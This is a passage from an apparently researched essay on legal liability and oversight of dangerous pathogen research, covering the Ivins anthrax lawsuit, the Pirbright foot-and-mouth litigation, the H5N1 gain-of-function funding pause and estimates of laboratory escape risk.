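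In a 1988 Supreme Court case, naval personnel had found a drunk serviceman with a rifle in a hospital and left him there, and he later shot at a passing car. The Court reasoned that his employment was irrelevant because they would have owed the public the same care if he had been a civilian visitor. The United States argued that Ivins's case was the opposite, because locks and fences do not stop a scientist who has permission to handle anthrax. It argued that only better hiring and supervision, which are an employer's responsibilities, could have stopped him.

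If an unknown outsider had sent the letters, the assault exception did not apply, but the family had to show that government carelessness had let that person obtain the anthrax. The spores were genetically similar to a batch that Ivins kept, but the Army had lawfully sent portions of that batch to private laboratories, including Battelle's. ProPublica reported that as many as 219 people had access to spores from his flask. The family's own psychiatric expert testified that nobody could tell which security failings led to the attacks without knowing who was responsible.

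Under the first half of this argument, stronger evidence that the Army's own scientist was the killer perversely strengthened the Army's claim to immunity. The argument was not certain to succeed, though. Florida had recognised a duty that any laboratory owes the public, whether or not it employs the thief, and Hurley could have held that this duty was independent of Ivins's job.

In another filing that summer, the government's lawyers undercut the FBI's case against Ivins by writing that he lacked the equipment in his containment laboratory to make the powder. They soon filed ten corrections.

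The case settled before Hurley could rule. In November 2011, with a trial due early the next year, the government agreed to pay the family $2.5 million, about 5% of their original demand. Their lawyers could take up to $625,000 of it. The government denied liability, and the family's lawyers had to return the confidential documents they had obtained. No other suit for any of the 22 victims had got as far. ProPublica's account of the settlement does not mention Battelle.

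The payment probably did little to make the Army laboratory more careful. Settlements under the Federal Tort Claims Act normally come from a central Treasury fund rather than the budget of the agency that caused the harm. A government laboratory may therefore lose only time and reputation in a $2.5 million settlement that a private laboratory would have to pay for itself.

### When the victim works in the laboratory

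If Robert Stevens had been a technician at Fort Detrick, his family could not have brought this case. The Federal Employees' Compensation Act pays the medical costs of civilian federal workers who fall ill because of their jobs, and usually two-thirds of their lost wages, or three-quarters if they have dependants. In return, they and their families cannot sue the government for negligence. Soldiers cannot sue either, under a separate rule the Supreme Court created in 1950.

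State workers' compensation schemes make the same exchange for employees of private laboratories and most universities. A technician has to prove only that the illness came from the job, which is easy for a disease nobody else in town has and much harder for ordinary influenza. The employee normally cannot reject the payments and sue instead. Most states allow a lawsuit if the employer meant to cause the injury, but even gross carelessness is often not enough.

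The bar protects only the employer. A technician can still sue the manufacturer of a faulty safety cabinet, for example. Robert Stevens breathed in the spores at work, so workers' compensation may well have prevented a suit against the publisher that employed him, but it did not protect the laboratories. In many states, a technician's spouse who catches the disease at home can also bring a separate claim, but must prove everything a stranger would.

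Workers' compensation gives laboratories some financial reason to protect their staff, because insurers often charge employers more when they have many claims. But the employer pays for only part of the harm its employees suffer. Laboratory staff face the greatest risk from an experiment, yet their injuries cost the laboratory a fixed and fairly modest amount.

### The drains at Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease returned to Surrey in August 2007, on farms a few miles from Pirbright, the site the agriculture minister had blamed in 1960. In September the government declared the outbreak over and lifted its restrictions. Days later vets confirmed the disease on two more farms near Egham, where officials soon killed 940 animals, according to WSWS (2007), a socialist news site.

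Two organisations worked with the virus at Pirbright. The Institute for Animal Health was a government-funded research body, and Merial was a private company that rented part of the site and made foot-and-mouth vaccine there. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed both.

Official investigators found it much easier to explain how the virus escaped than Shooter had in Birmingham. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that waste water containing live virus had probably leaked from old and badly maintained drains, and that vehicles from building work on the site had carried contaminated soil past the first infected farm. It could not establish for certain whether the virus came from the institute or Merial, because both had been using the same strain and shared the drains. It also found that the institute, Merial and Defra had disagreed for some time about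 who was responsible for maintaining the drains.

The disease reached few farms, but the government restricted the movement of animals across all of Great Britain, and the EU banned exports. The last restrictions ended on 31 December. Iain Anderson, who reviewed the outbreak for the government, estimated that it cost taxpayers about £47 million and the livestock industry roughly £100 million.

### Seven farmers who got their money

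Backed by the National Farmers' Union, 14 livestock farmers sued the institute, Merial and Defra in test cases for many others. Officials had slaughtered the livestock of seven farmers because the animals had, or might have had, the disease. The other seven had healthy animals that they could not sell or move.

The first seven farmers got all the money they claimed. Mr Justice Tugendhat described how this happened in a later ruling on legal costs, *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* (2009). In August 2008, before the farmers had started proceedings, the institute and Merial offered to pay whatever damages a court would have awarded if the farmers had won. The farmers' solicitors refused because they also wanted an admission of liability. In December the institute and Merial offered the full sums claimed, although they thought the figures inflated. The two sides settled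 on 20 February 2009, the last working day before the hearing. Defra was not a party to the agreement.

The institute and Merial never admitted liability. Their solicitors wrote that each defendant believed any liability lay with one of the others, so none would ever admit it. This was predictable, since the defendants shared a drain. It did not hurt these seven farmers, because the institute and Merial had offered to be jointly liable, so a farmer could collect the whole sum from either. But it meant that no court ever decided whose virus had escaped or who should have repaired the pipes.

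### Seven farmers who lost

The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the other seven claims without a trial. To decide that request, he assumed that carelessness by the institute or Merial had let the virus out through the drains. He still ruled against the farmers on 31 March 2009, in a judgment that Old Square Chambers summarised.

The farmers had lost sales and milk production, and had paid to feed animals they would otherwise have sold. Some animals had also put on too much weight, lost condition or become unwell in overcrowded conditions. The defendants called all of this pure economic loss, but the judge accepted that the farmers had a real prospect of proving that some of it was physical. Physical damage normally means tangible harm to property from an outside cause, and an animal that grows too fat or too thin because it cannot leave the farm might count, though the judge would have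 needed more detail to decide.

Everything else was pure economic loss. The farmers proposed a category in between, for money lost because something had interfered with their use of physical property. The judge rejected it, so the rule under which the Surrey auctioneers had lost applied to this money too. Other claimants had lost under that rule despite having contracts with the owner of the damaged property, and these farmers were in a weaker position because they had no contract with the owners of the infected animals.

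The remaining issue was the possible physical damage to the overweight and unwell animals, on which the judge had to go further than the Surrey auctioneers' case had. He held that the defendants owed no duty to prevent this damage either, because it was indirect. The virus never reached these animals, which suffered because the government had restricted movement after it reached others.

The farmers argued that their losses were foreseeable because everyone who works with foot-and-mouth virus knows that an outbreak brings restrictions that close the livestock trade. They said a laboratory's duty should therefore extend to the people those restrictions hurt. The judge replied that the restrictions had also hurt hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers. If the farmers could recover their losses, he saw no principled way to refuse the others, and the courts had refused auctioneers since the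 1960s.

The claims in nuisance and under *Rylands v Fletcher* also failed because of the economic loss rule. Nuisance is interference with a neighbour's use of land, for example by smoke or flooding, and a claimant may not need to prove carelessness in the ordinary way. The judge applied the rule to these claims partly because it began in an 1875 case about water escaping from a pipe. Besides, a government order had interfered with these farmers' use of their land, and nothing had come onto it from Pirbright.

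This last point is awkward for dangerous research because quarantine, the proper response to an escape, replaces harm that a laboratory would have to pay for with harm that it would not. The quicker and stricter the quarantine is, the fewer animals or people catch the disease. The farmers at the seven farms could have claimed for infected animals if officials had let the virus spread to them, but they had no claim because the restrictions kept it out.

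FarmingUK's *United Kingdom-Landmark court decision* criticized the judge for putting policy ahead of the merits and justice of the case. The criticism is partly fair, since he assumed the defendants were careless and still ruled for them because of what a different result might lead to. But a High Court judge has little freedom to abandon a rule that higher courts have repeatedly applied. The farmers' lawyers had a realistic chance of changing the rule only on appeal, and they did not seek one.

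### The cost of suing

In England the losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs, and in July 2009 Tugendhat ordered the seven unsuccessful farmers to pay those of all three defendants. The seven who had received their money in full also had to pay costs. They had ended up with nothing better than the formal offer of August 2008, which had expired on the 29th, so they had to pay what the institute and Merial had spent on their claims from the next day. The judge reasoned that an admission of liability might matter in a libel case, but this case was entirely about compensation.

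The initial payments came to £820,000. Merial, whose total bill was at least £1.14 million, received £510,000 of that. The farmers' lawyers had filed a 129-page written argument with 117 extra precedents, and the institute's solicitors filled 442 ring binders with copies. The judge sympathised with the solicitors but declined to penalise the farmers further.

Few farmers could have taken that risk without a union behind them. Most victims will never sue if most of their loss is pure economic loss, which judges have for decades refused to compensate, and a failed challenge to that rule costs hundreds of thousands of pounds.

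### The floodgates argument

Judges call their fear of unlimited claims the "floodgates" argument. A single broken drain might produce thousands of claims, which would take years to hear and could bankrupt a defendant for a fairly ordinary mistake. The total would also depend on things the defendant couldn't control, such as how long ministers kept the markets closed, so the risk would be hard to insure. And, as the farmers discovered, once a court compensates one group, it is hard to find a principled reason to refuse others.

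Economists add that one business's financial loss is often another's gain. If a quarantine closes one town's market, farmers may sell in the next town, where auctioneers earn more than usual. Society then loses less than the closed market does, so a laboratory that had to compensate everyone who lost money would pay for more harm than it caused.

Most of these reasons to limit liability are weaker in the Pirbright case than in general. The restrictions covered the whole country, so few British businesses gained from them. The victims were also predictable, because British law already set out what would happen after an outbreak, and livestock farmers were an obvious and fairly well-defined group. Tugendhat wrote that a successful claim would have been worth many millions of pounds, which is large but not unlimited. The virus could also have produced a bill of that size by infecting enough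 animals, and the economic loss rule would not have protected the defendants then, because it limits the kinds of harm a laboratory pays for, not the amount.

It is still hard to decide whose losses should be compensated. A court could have compensated only the farmers, but a haulier whose lorries stood empty for the same months would reasonably have asked why. Legislatures can draw arbitrary lines more easily than judges can. After a tanker spill, for example, an international fund pays fishermen for lost income even if the oil never touched their boats, up to a fixed total for each spill. It still refuses claims it considers too remote, including one from a Scottish company that bred young salmon and lost its customers after a spill. That company's case was one of the precedents in the Pirbright case.

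In Florida, Anstead treated a risk too large to measure as a reason to let victims sue, whereas in England the prospect of claims without a clear limit was a reason not to allow them. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because the Florida case was about a death and the English one was mostly about money. A Florida shopkeeper who lost trade because of an anthrax scare would still face the American version of the economic loss rule.

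The harm from an escape, *h*, is the sum of direct damage, *d*, and all other harm, *e*. Society is best off if the laboratory minimises *x + p(x)(d + e)*, where *x* is again its spending on care and *p(x)* is the chance of an escape. A laboratory that pays only for direct damage minimises *x + p(x)d* instead, so it has less reason to spend on care.

Suppose that an escape would cost £150 million, of which £7.5 million is direct damage, and that a £1 million repair to the drains would remove a 1 in 50 chance of it. The repair is worth £3 million to society but only £150,000 to the laboratory, which will not make it if damages are its only concern. Even if half the indirect loss were matched by offsetting gains of the kind the economists describe, the repair would be worth almost £1.6 million to society, still more than its £1 million cost.

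Merial was a large commercial enterprise, so limited assets do not explain this shortfall, although they did explain the one at the institute with $50 million. Ten times the assets would not have changed what Merial owed to farmers with healthy animals. For the same reason, requiring a laboratory to carry insurance would not help these victims unless the law made the laboratory liable to them. Mondaq (2009) described the Pirbright judgment as "reassuring for liability insurers".

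Sharing the site weakens the incentive further. If three organisations each expect to pay a third of the damages, the repair is worth £50,000 to each. They could split the cost, but each has a reason to wait for the others. An argument like the one over who maintained the Pirbright drains is roughly what one would expect.

A regulator can order a repair that nobody has a financial reason to make. Defra was the regulator at Pirbright, and the farmers alleged that it had licensed the work knowing that the drains were faulty. The case ended before any court examined the allegation.

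## 2011 to 2017: the bird flu experiments and the US funding pause

The viruses that escaped in Birmingham and at Pirbright were ordinary strains. In 2011 two groups of flu researchers reported that they had made new strains, and the US government spent the next six years deciding which experiments of this kind to fund. The dispute was first about bioterrorism, then shifted to escapes after accidents in the government's own laboratories in 2014.

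### What the two groups wanted to know

By 2011 H5N1 had been infecting people for 14 years without spreading easily between them, and nobody knew whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison tried to find out, both with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Fouchier's group altered H5N1 until it spread through the air between ferrets. None of the ferrets that caught it this way died, according to Herfst, Schrauwen and colleagues (2012), in *Airborne transmission of influenza A/H5N1 virus between ferrets*. A common antiviral drug still worked against it. Kawaoka's group combined a surface protein from H5N1 with the rest of the H1N1 virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. This hybrid also spread between ferrets and made them ill without killing any. *Experimental adaptation of an influenza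 H5 HA confers respiratory droplet transmission* (2012) cautions that the same changes might not make a wholly avian H5N1 virus transmissible.

The two papers showed that H5-type bird flu could become transmissible between mammals, but not how likely that was in nature or what the altered viruses would do in people.

The published results sound milder than the first news of them. In 2011, Fouchier had described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes this remark in its account of the uproar that followed.

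### The dispute over publication

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts on research that others could misuse, to review both drafts. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but not the methods. Its members feared that somebody would follow the details to make a similar virus. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences and compared the moment to Asilomar.

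The plan depended on passing the withheld details to people with a good reason to have them, such as health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating. The 22 participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012 concluded that this would not work. No system existed for deciding who qualified or for keeping the details secret. Competent virologists could also guess what was missing, because the methods were well known. The participants preferred full publication after a delay.

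The board met again in March to consider revised drafts, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers did not show how to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. After seeing unpublished field data, they also believed that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and they worried that secrecy would damage cooperation with the countries that supply virus samples.

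The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the facts. Fouchier's airborne virus seemed to them as harmful as the H5N1 it came from. They doubted that a natural virus would evolve by the same route, and they thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a transmissible strain before it spread. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) accepted the majority's advice for the government, and both papers were published in full by June.

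Concern about accidents played a small part in this. The board checked the laboratories' precautions, found them appropriate and recommended a review of the rules for future work. But cutting the methods from a paper does nothing to prevent accidents, such as a torn glove, in the laboratory that did the research.

### A moratorium without the force of law

The researchers themselves did more to prevent accidents. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day moratorium on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with the viruses they had already made. They extended the moratorium to a year. In January 2013 they lifted it for countries that had settled their rules for the research.

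The United States had not settled its own rules for this research, and the NIH could stop only the work it funded. Kawaoka therefore had to wait, while Fouchier prepared to restart the part of his work that the NIH did not fund, according to *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) from CIDRAP, the news service of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had compared the risks with the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also said the lack of such a study was regrettable, but that the year had produced better explanations of the precautions. Michael Osterholm, who directed the Minnesota centre and sat on the advisory board, trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to work safely but was less sure about the laboratories that might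 copy them.

In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, set seven conditions for funding H5N1 experiments of this kind. One was that the virus could arise naturally. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, considers this the most important condition. A virus that could not arise naturally can cause a pandemic only if a laboratory loses control of it, so studying it creates a danger and protects people from very little.

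### Three lapses in the summer of 2014

On 5 June 2014, scientists in a bioterrorism laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began testing a faster way to identify anthrax. They treated live bacteria to kill them, saw nothing growing on a test plate after 24 hours, and sent samples to level 2 laboratories, where staff wear less protection. On 13 June a colleague noticed bacteria growing on the plate.

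The CDC offered antibiotics to 81 staff and later concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed. None developed symptoms. Follow-up tests suggested that the samples sent out, which had been treated for much longer than the one on the plate, were probably dead. The CDC's director, Frieden, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the main cause was the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. The scientists had also used an unapproved method, had not known of published research showing that it was inadequate, and had chosen a virulent strain when a less dangerous one would have done.

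Another CDC laboratory had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Frieden dated the contamination to March. The recipients discovered it in May and told the CDC laboratory, but Frieden did not hear until July. CDC (2014) dates the incident to 23 May rather than March, and attributes it to a scientist who departed from good practice, the lack of an approved protocol, and staff who did not understand that they had to report such incidents. Both laboratories handled the sample under enhanced level 3 precautions, so the CDC thought the incident had endangered nobody.

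Then, on 1 July, six forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. Someone should have removed or destroyed them 35 years earlier, soon after Janet Parker's death in Birmingham.

Frieden closed the anthrax laboratory and stopped all biological material from leaving the CDC's level 3 and 4 laboratories until each had passed a review. The CDC put one official in charge of laboratory safety, recruited outside advisers and began testing flu samples for contamination before they left. The government also asked its laboratories to stop and check their procedures. Seema Lakdawala, then a researcher at the NIH, told Undark that she and her colleagues spent about a month going through hundreds of thousands of flu samples.

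None of the three lapses involved an enhanced virus, and none is known to have made anyone ill. They were alarming because the CDC and the NIH publish the national biosafety manual. Frieden also admitted that after earlier incidents, including a 2006 shipment of live anthrax from the same laboratory, the CDC had corrected individual mistakes without addressing the pattern. An injured member of the public could have cited that admission as evidence of negligence. But most of the people at risk were federal employees, who could have claimed workers' compensation but could not have sued.

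Discovery took eight days in one case, about two months in another and decades in the third. Such delays are less dangerous when an infected person can't pass the infection on. If a worker had caught a flu virus that spreads between people, it could have passed through several households in eight days.

### The funding pause

That July about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, helped organise the meeting. In a statement, the group asked scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had assessed the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied with its own statement that such research was safe and essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to compare accurately with its risks. Hundreds of people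 signed each statement.

The White House announced a pause on 17 October 2014. Under U.S. Government (2014), federal agencies would release no new money for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make certain viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The pause covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Researchers could still test natural strains unless they expected the tests to have either effect. The head of an agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government only asked everyone else doing such research, including privately funded laboratories, to stop.

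The NIH at first identified 18 projects, according to an HHS question-and-answer sheet. The final count was 21, and 10 of those later received exemptions, Collins told reporters (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). Five of the exempt projects were on flu and five on MERS (TheBlaze (2017), relaying the New York Times).

Some of the stop orders were too broad. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told the advisory board that hers covered surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation, KCUR (2014) reported. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he said he had no plans to create a new virus.

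The pause did not address the lapses that had prompted it, which better procedures at the CDC might have prevented. But the case for enhancing viruses had relied partly on the assurance that good laboratories rarely make mistakes, and that summer's lapses had made this harder to believe.

### From the risk study to new rules

The government expected to finish within a year but took more than three. It held two public symposia and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, which delivered about 1,000 pages in April 2016.

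The advisory board drew on the study for its own conclusions a few weeks later. It decided that only a narrow group of experiments needed extra review, those likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The pause had covered three kinds of virus, while the board's definition covered any pathogen with those traits, whatever microbe the experiment started with. The board set no numerical limit on risk and asked only that the potential benefits justify it.

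Some researchers objected that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein replied that a safety rule has to be based on expected results, because it is useless to learn afterward that nobody should have done the experiment.

Epstein was working in the White House science office at the time and helped turn the board's advice into guidance, published in January 2017. HHS adopted its own version that December and lifted the pause. The framework is usually known as P3CO, for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. It lists eight criteria:

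- independent experts have judged the research scientifically sound
- the pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic
- the potential benefits justify the potential risks
- no equally effective method would be safer
- the researchers and their institution can work safely and respond quickly to accidents
- they will communicate the results responsibly
- the funding allows continuing oversight
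- the work is ethically justifiable

The White House guidance required projects to satisfy all eight criteria. HHS wrote that its reviewers would "consider" them, which seems to let reviewers weigh a project's strength on one criterion against its weakness on another.

Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt, although the board had named them only as examples of work that would not normally need review. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins, objected in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that making a strain in the name of surveillance does not make it safer.

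### Four projects in seven years

A committee of HHS officials, whose names were not public, carried out the reviews. This was supposed to guard against the funding agency's conflict of interest, but the committee saw only the projects the agency sent. In practice, the NIH decided which of the projects it wanted to fund might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen and so needed review.

Between 2017 and 2024 the committee reviewed four projects. Two were left over from the pause, and it approved both with changes. It considered a third in 2019, and the NIH then funded only the parts that did not involve enhanced pathogens. It rejected the fourth in 2024.

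The rejected project was probably one that a scientist described anonymously to Undark. The team had applied in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened version of the virus that causes COVID-19. They argued that the project did not need the special review, but the NIH overruled them. The project was turned down in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Imperiale, who had voted to publish the 2011 papers, said he would need more information to judge the science but thought the process was far too slow.

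Epstein had expected the committee to review many more than four cases, as he explained in Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic*. When other researchers surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did work that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein thinks that either these respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research never reached the committee. The 63 may represent fewer than 63 institutions, since several could have worked at the same one. Still, four reviews would be about right only if most of the 63 were wrong about their institutions' work.

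### What the experiments can teach

Supporters of the experiments argue that similar mutations are already occurring in nature. If two H5N1 samples each carry a different worrying mutation, a virus with both could emerge, and a laboratory can find out beforehand whether it would spread. Health officials would then know which changes to look for and which strains to make vaccines against. Kawaoka says his work has already shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. He told WGBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013) that "not doing the research is really putting us in danger".

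Later evidence supports the premise. *Risk assessment of a highly pathogenic H5N1 influenza virus from mink* describes an experiment in which a virus from mink spread through the air to two of four ferrets. H5N1 had moved toward airborne spread between mammals without Fouchier's intervention. The experiment also suggests that testing naturally occurring viruses is a safer way to get some of the information, and the 2014 pause allowed such tests.

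Lipsitch doubts that scientists can learn much about other strains from results in one. In the late 2000s a drug-resistant flu virus spread around the world carrying a mutation that virologists had already studied. The mutation had crippled a common strain in the laboratory, but it became an advantage as that strain continued to evolve in nature. A list of dangerous mutations could therefore raise false alarms and miss real threats. The dissenters on the advisory board had made a similar objection to Fouchier's paper.

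Kawaoka disputes that safer methods can replace his experiments. He is plainly right about some questions, and Lipsitch agrees that only a dangerous experiment can show for certain whether a particular strain could easily become transmissible. But Lipsitch argues that the answer has little value, because every natural strain is different. The P3CO criterion on safer alternatives has a related weakness, because a scientist who frames the question narrowly enough can always say that no other method would answer it.

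Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, defends the research more broadly, arguing that nobody can predict where the next useful result will come from. That is true of most science, but it is a weak reason to choose this experiment over a harmless one, which may produce equally useful surprises.

A disappointing flu study normally wastes a grant, but an escaped virus could start a pandemic. Scientists disagree widely about how likely that is. Lipsitch worries less about faulty air filters than about a worker who leaves the lab without knowing they are infected. Kawaoka answers that researchers take every precaution and that critics who want zero risk will never be satisfied. But critics can object without demanding zero risk, because even a very small chance of a pandemic may be too much if an experiment's practical benefit is small.

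### No provision for victims

The government's policies on these experiments, from the redaction plan to P3CO, controlled either publication or funding. The researchers' own moratorium stopped some experiments for a year. None of these measures required laboratories to carry insurance, created a compensation fund or changed what a victim has to prove to be compensated. P3CO reviewers had to consider whether an institution could respond rapidly to an accident, but not whether it could pay for the harm. The government's 1976 rules on recombinant DNA had not dealt with compensation either.

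The reviews could still affect a lawsuit. An institution whose project had passed one could argue that it had taken reasonable care, since the government had examined and approved its precautions. But it could hardly claim that a pandemic was unforeseeable after applying for permission to work with a potential pandemic pathogen. Epstein made a similar point to Undark when he listed the defences a laboratory might try.

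Suing the officials' department for approving the project would probably fail, because the discretionary-function exception protects policy choices such as weighing an experiment's risks against its benefits.

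## 2003 to 2026: estimates of escape risk and proposals for compulsory insurance

Kawaoka and Lipsitch disagreed partly about how often dangerous viruses escape from laboratories. In 2014, Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby used some of the accident records that laboratories had kept for years to estimate how many deaths one year of gain-of-function research would cause on average. In 2016, three researchers at Oxford proposed including the cost of those expected deaths in the price of the research.

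### Six laboratory infections with SARS

The coronavirus that causes SARS killed nearly 800 people before health officials stopped its spread in July 2003. By the following spring, it had also infected six laboratory workers. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists one in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four at a single laboratory in China. The Taiwanese laboratory was biosafety level 4, the highest, and the other two were level 3. The list dates all six infections to 2003, but the four in China happened in early 2004.

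The patient in Singapore was a student working with a sample of West Nile virus that, unknown to him, also contained the SARS virus. The patient in Taiwan cleaned up a spill, then flew to a conference in Singapore before he felt ill. Both recovered, and neither infected anyone else.

The Chinese infections had worse consequences. A graduate student at a national virology institute in Beijing fell ill in March 2004. Her mother, who looked after her, caught SARS and died. A nurse who treated the student caught it and passed it on. In all, seven people outside the laboratory fell ill, and the authorities put hundreds more under observation. The probable cause was a batch of virus that staff handled in an ordinary room after a treatment that failed to kill all of it. CDC scientists took a similar risk with anthrax ten years later.

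One of the six infected workers is known to have started a chain of infections, which officials broke within weeks. It helped that SARS patients are most infectious when they are plainly ill, so doctors can find and isolate them, whereas people with flu can pass it on before they feel any symptoms.

### What the counts leave out

Stuart Blacksell and colleagues published a broader count in *The Lancet Microbe* in 2023, covering 2000 to 2021. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that they found 309 incidents, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens, and attributed 69.3% of the incidents to procedural errors by staff. Three-quarters of the escapes involved microbes in risk group 3, the second most dangerous of four classes.

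Calculating a rate from 309 incidents requires knowing how many laboratories were operating. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* puts the number of level 4 laboratories at 38 around 2010, but gives only a rough figure of several thousand for level 3, including 1,362 in the United States.

American records are better for the most dangerous microbes, because laboratories must report releases of them to the CDC. The same paper gives 639 reports from 2004 to 2010, 11 of which involved an infected worker. None of the 11 workers died or infected anyone else. This is reassuring about those microbes but weak evidence about flu, because most of them were bacteria that people rarely catch from each other.

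Canada also requires reports. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, six of them with the common gut bacteria *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. Most of those infected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens, which suggests inexperience explains few of these accidents.

All such counts, and the infection rates calculated from them, are probably too low. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found that every earlier list was incomplete, partly because the lists depend on laboratories reporting their own mistakes.

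The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample, however, because a worker with a mild fever may never take a test, while a death is hard to hide. Lists therefore tend to overstate the share of infections that kill and to miss those in which the infected person felt well enough to go out, which matter most for a virus that spreads between people. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that the cause often remains unknown even when an infection is noticed, so the share due to procedural errors is also uncertain.

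### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated their estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) by multiplying a few numbers. It covers one laboratory working for a year with a flu virus that is both virulent and able to spread between people.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker is infected, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
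| Chance that the infection spreads out of control | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year (rounded) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| People infected, if a third of 7 billion catch it | 2.3 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Share of them who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 23 million | 1.4 billion |
| Average deaths per laboratory-year | about 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The last line is an average over many hypothetical years, nearly all with no deaths and a very few with tens of millions.

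The 0.2% comes from the American reports, in which four of the infections happened in level 3 laboratories over about 2,000 laboratory-years of work. With so few infections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from the level 3 laboratories of the US national institute for infectious diseases, which showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one a year for every 100 full-time workers. At that rate, a laboratory with several full-time staff would be at much greater risk than the table assumes.

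The chance of onward spread depends on *R*, the average number of people each patient infects. In a common simple model, an outbreak that starts with one person dies out by luck with probability 1/*R*, so a third of such infections take off if *R* is 1.5, and half do if *R* is 2. A sustained outbreak is less likely if a few patients do most of the infecting or if officials act quickly. A range of 5% to 60% covers these possibilities. It also includes the rate from the SARS infections, one chain in six cases, though six cases are weak evidence.

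Most of the gap between 2,000 and 1.4 million comes from the death rate, which differs by a factor of 60 between the columns. The high column uses 60%, the share of known H5N1 patients who died. That rate is probably much too high for a virus that spreads easily, because mild cases of H5N1 go uncounted and the airborne strains made in 2011 killed none of the ferrets that caught them through the air, so the low column is more useful.

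Even that column assumes that the virus would spread in people as it does in ferrets, which nobody can test. If the chance of that were one in ten, the low estimate would fall to about 200 deaths per laboratory-year, which would still be an extraordinary toll for a research project. Small risks also add up. At 0.2% a year for each laboratory, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one infection. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) concluded that a research programme of moderate size would put many lives at risk even on optimistic assumptions. It argued that the standards for medical experiments on people should apply, so that nobody should run such a programme if a safer one would bring the same benefits.

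### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is equivalent to once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

The estimates differ so much mainly because they treat precautions differently. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied the record of ordinary level 3 laboratories to flu. Fouchier objected that his laboratory was safer. His ferrets lived in sealed isolators, his staff wore respirators and had been vaccinated against H5N1, and anyone exposed would have received antiviral drugs and gone into quarantine. He reduced his risk estimate for each layer of protection and multiplied the reductions together.

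Multiplying the risk reductions from each layer of protection is correct only if the layers fail independently. Seven precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would then make an accident ten million times less likely. But antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. A worker who doesn't notice a torn glove gets neither, so those two layers fail together. If most incidents come from procedural errors, as Blacksell and colleagues found, a tired or rushed worker is also likely to weaken several precautions at once. That happened in Birmingham, where staff worked on the open bench and then walked out in the same gowns.

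Fouchier was right that an average over American laboratories may overstate the risk at a very good one, plausibly by a factor of ten or even 100. But no laboratory could have collected the evidence to support a factor of three million, because none has run long enough to show how often all its layers of protection fail at once. A good reputation is not enough evidence either, since the CDC's laboratories had one until the summer of 2014.

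### Making the project pay

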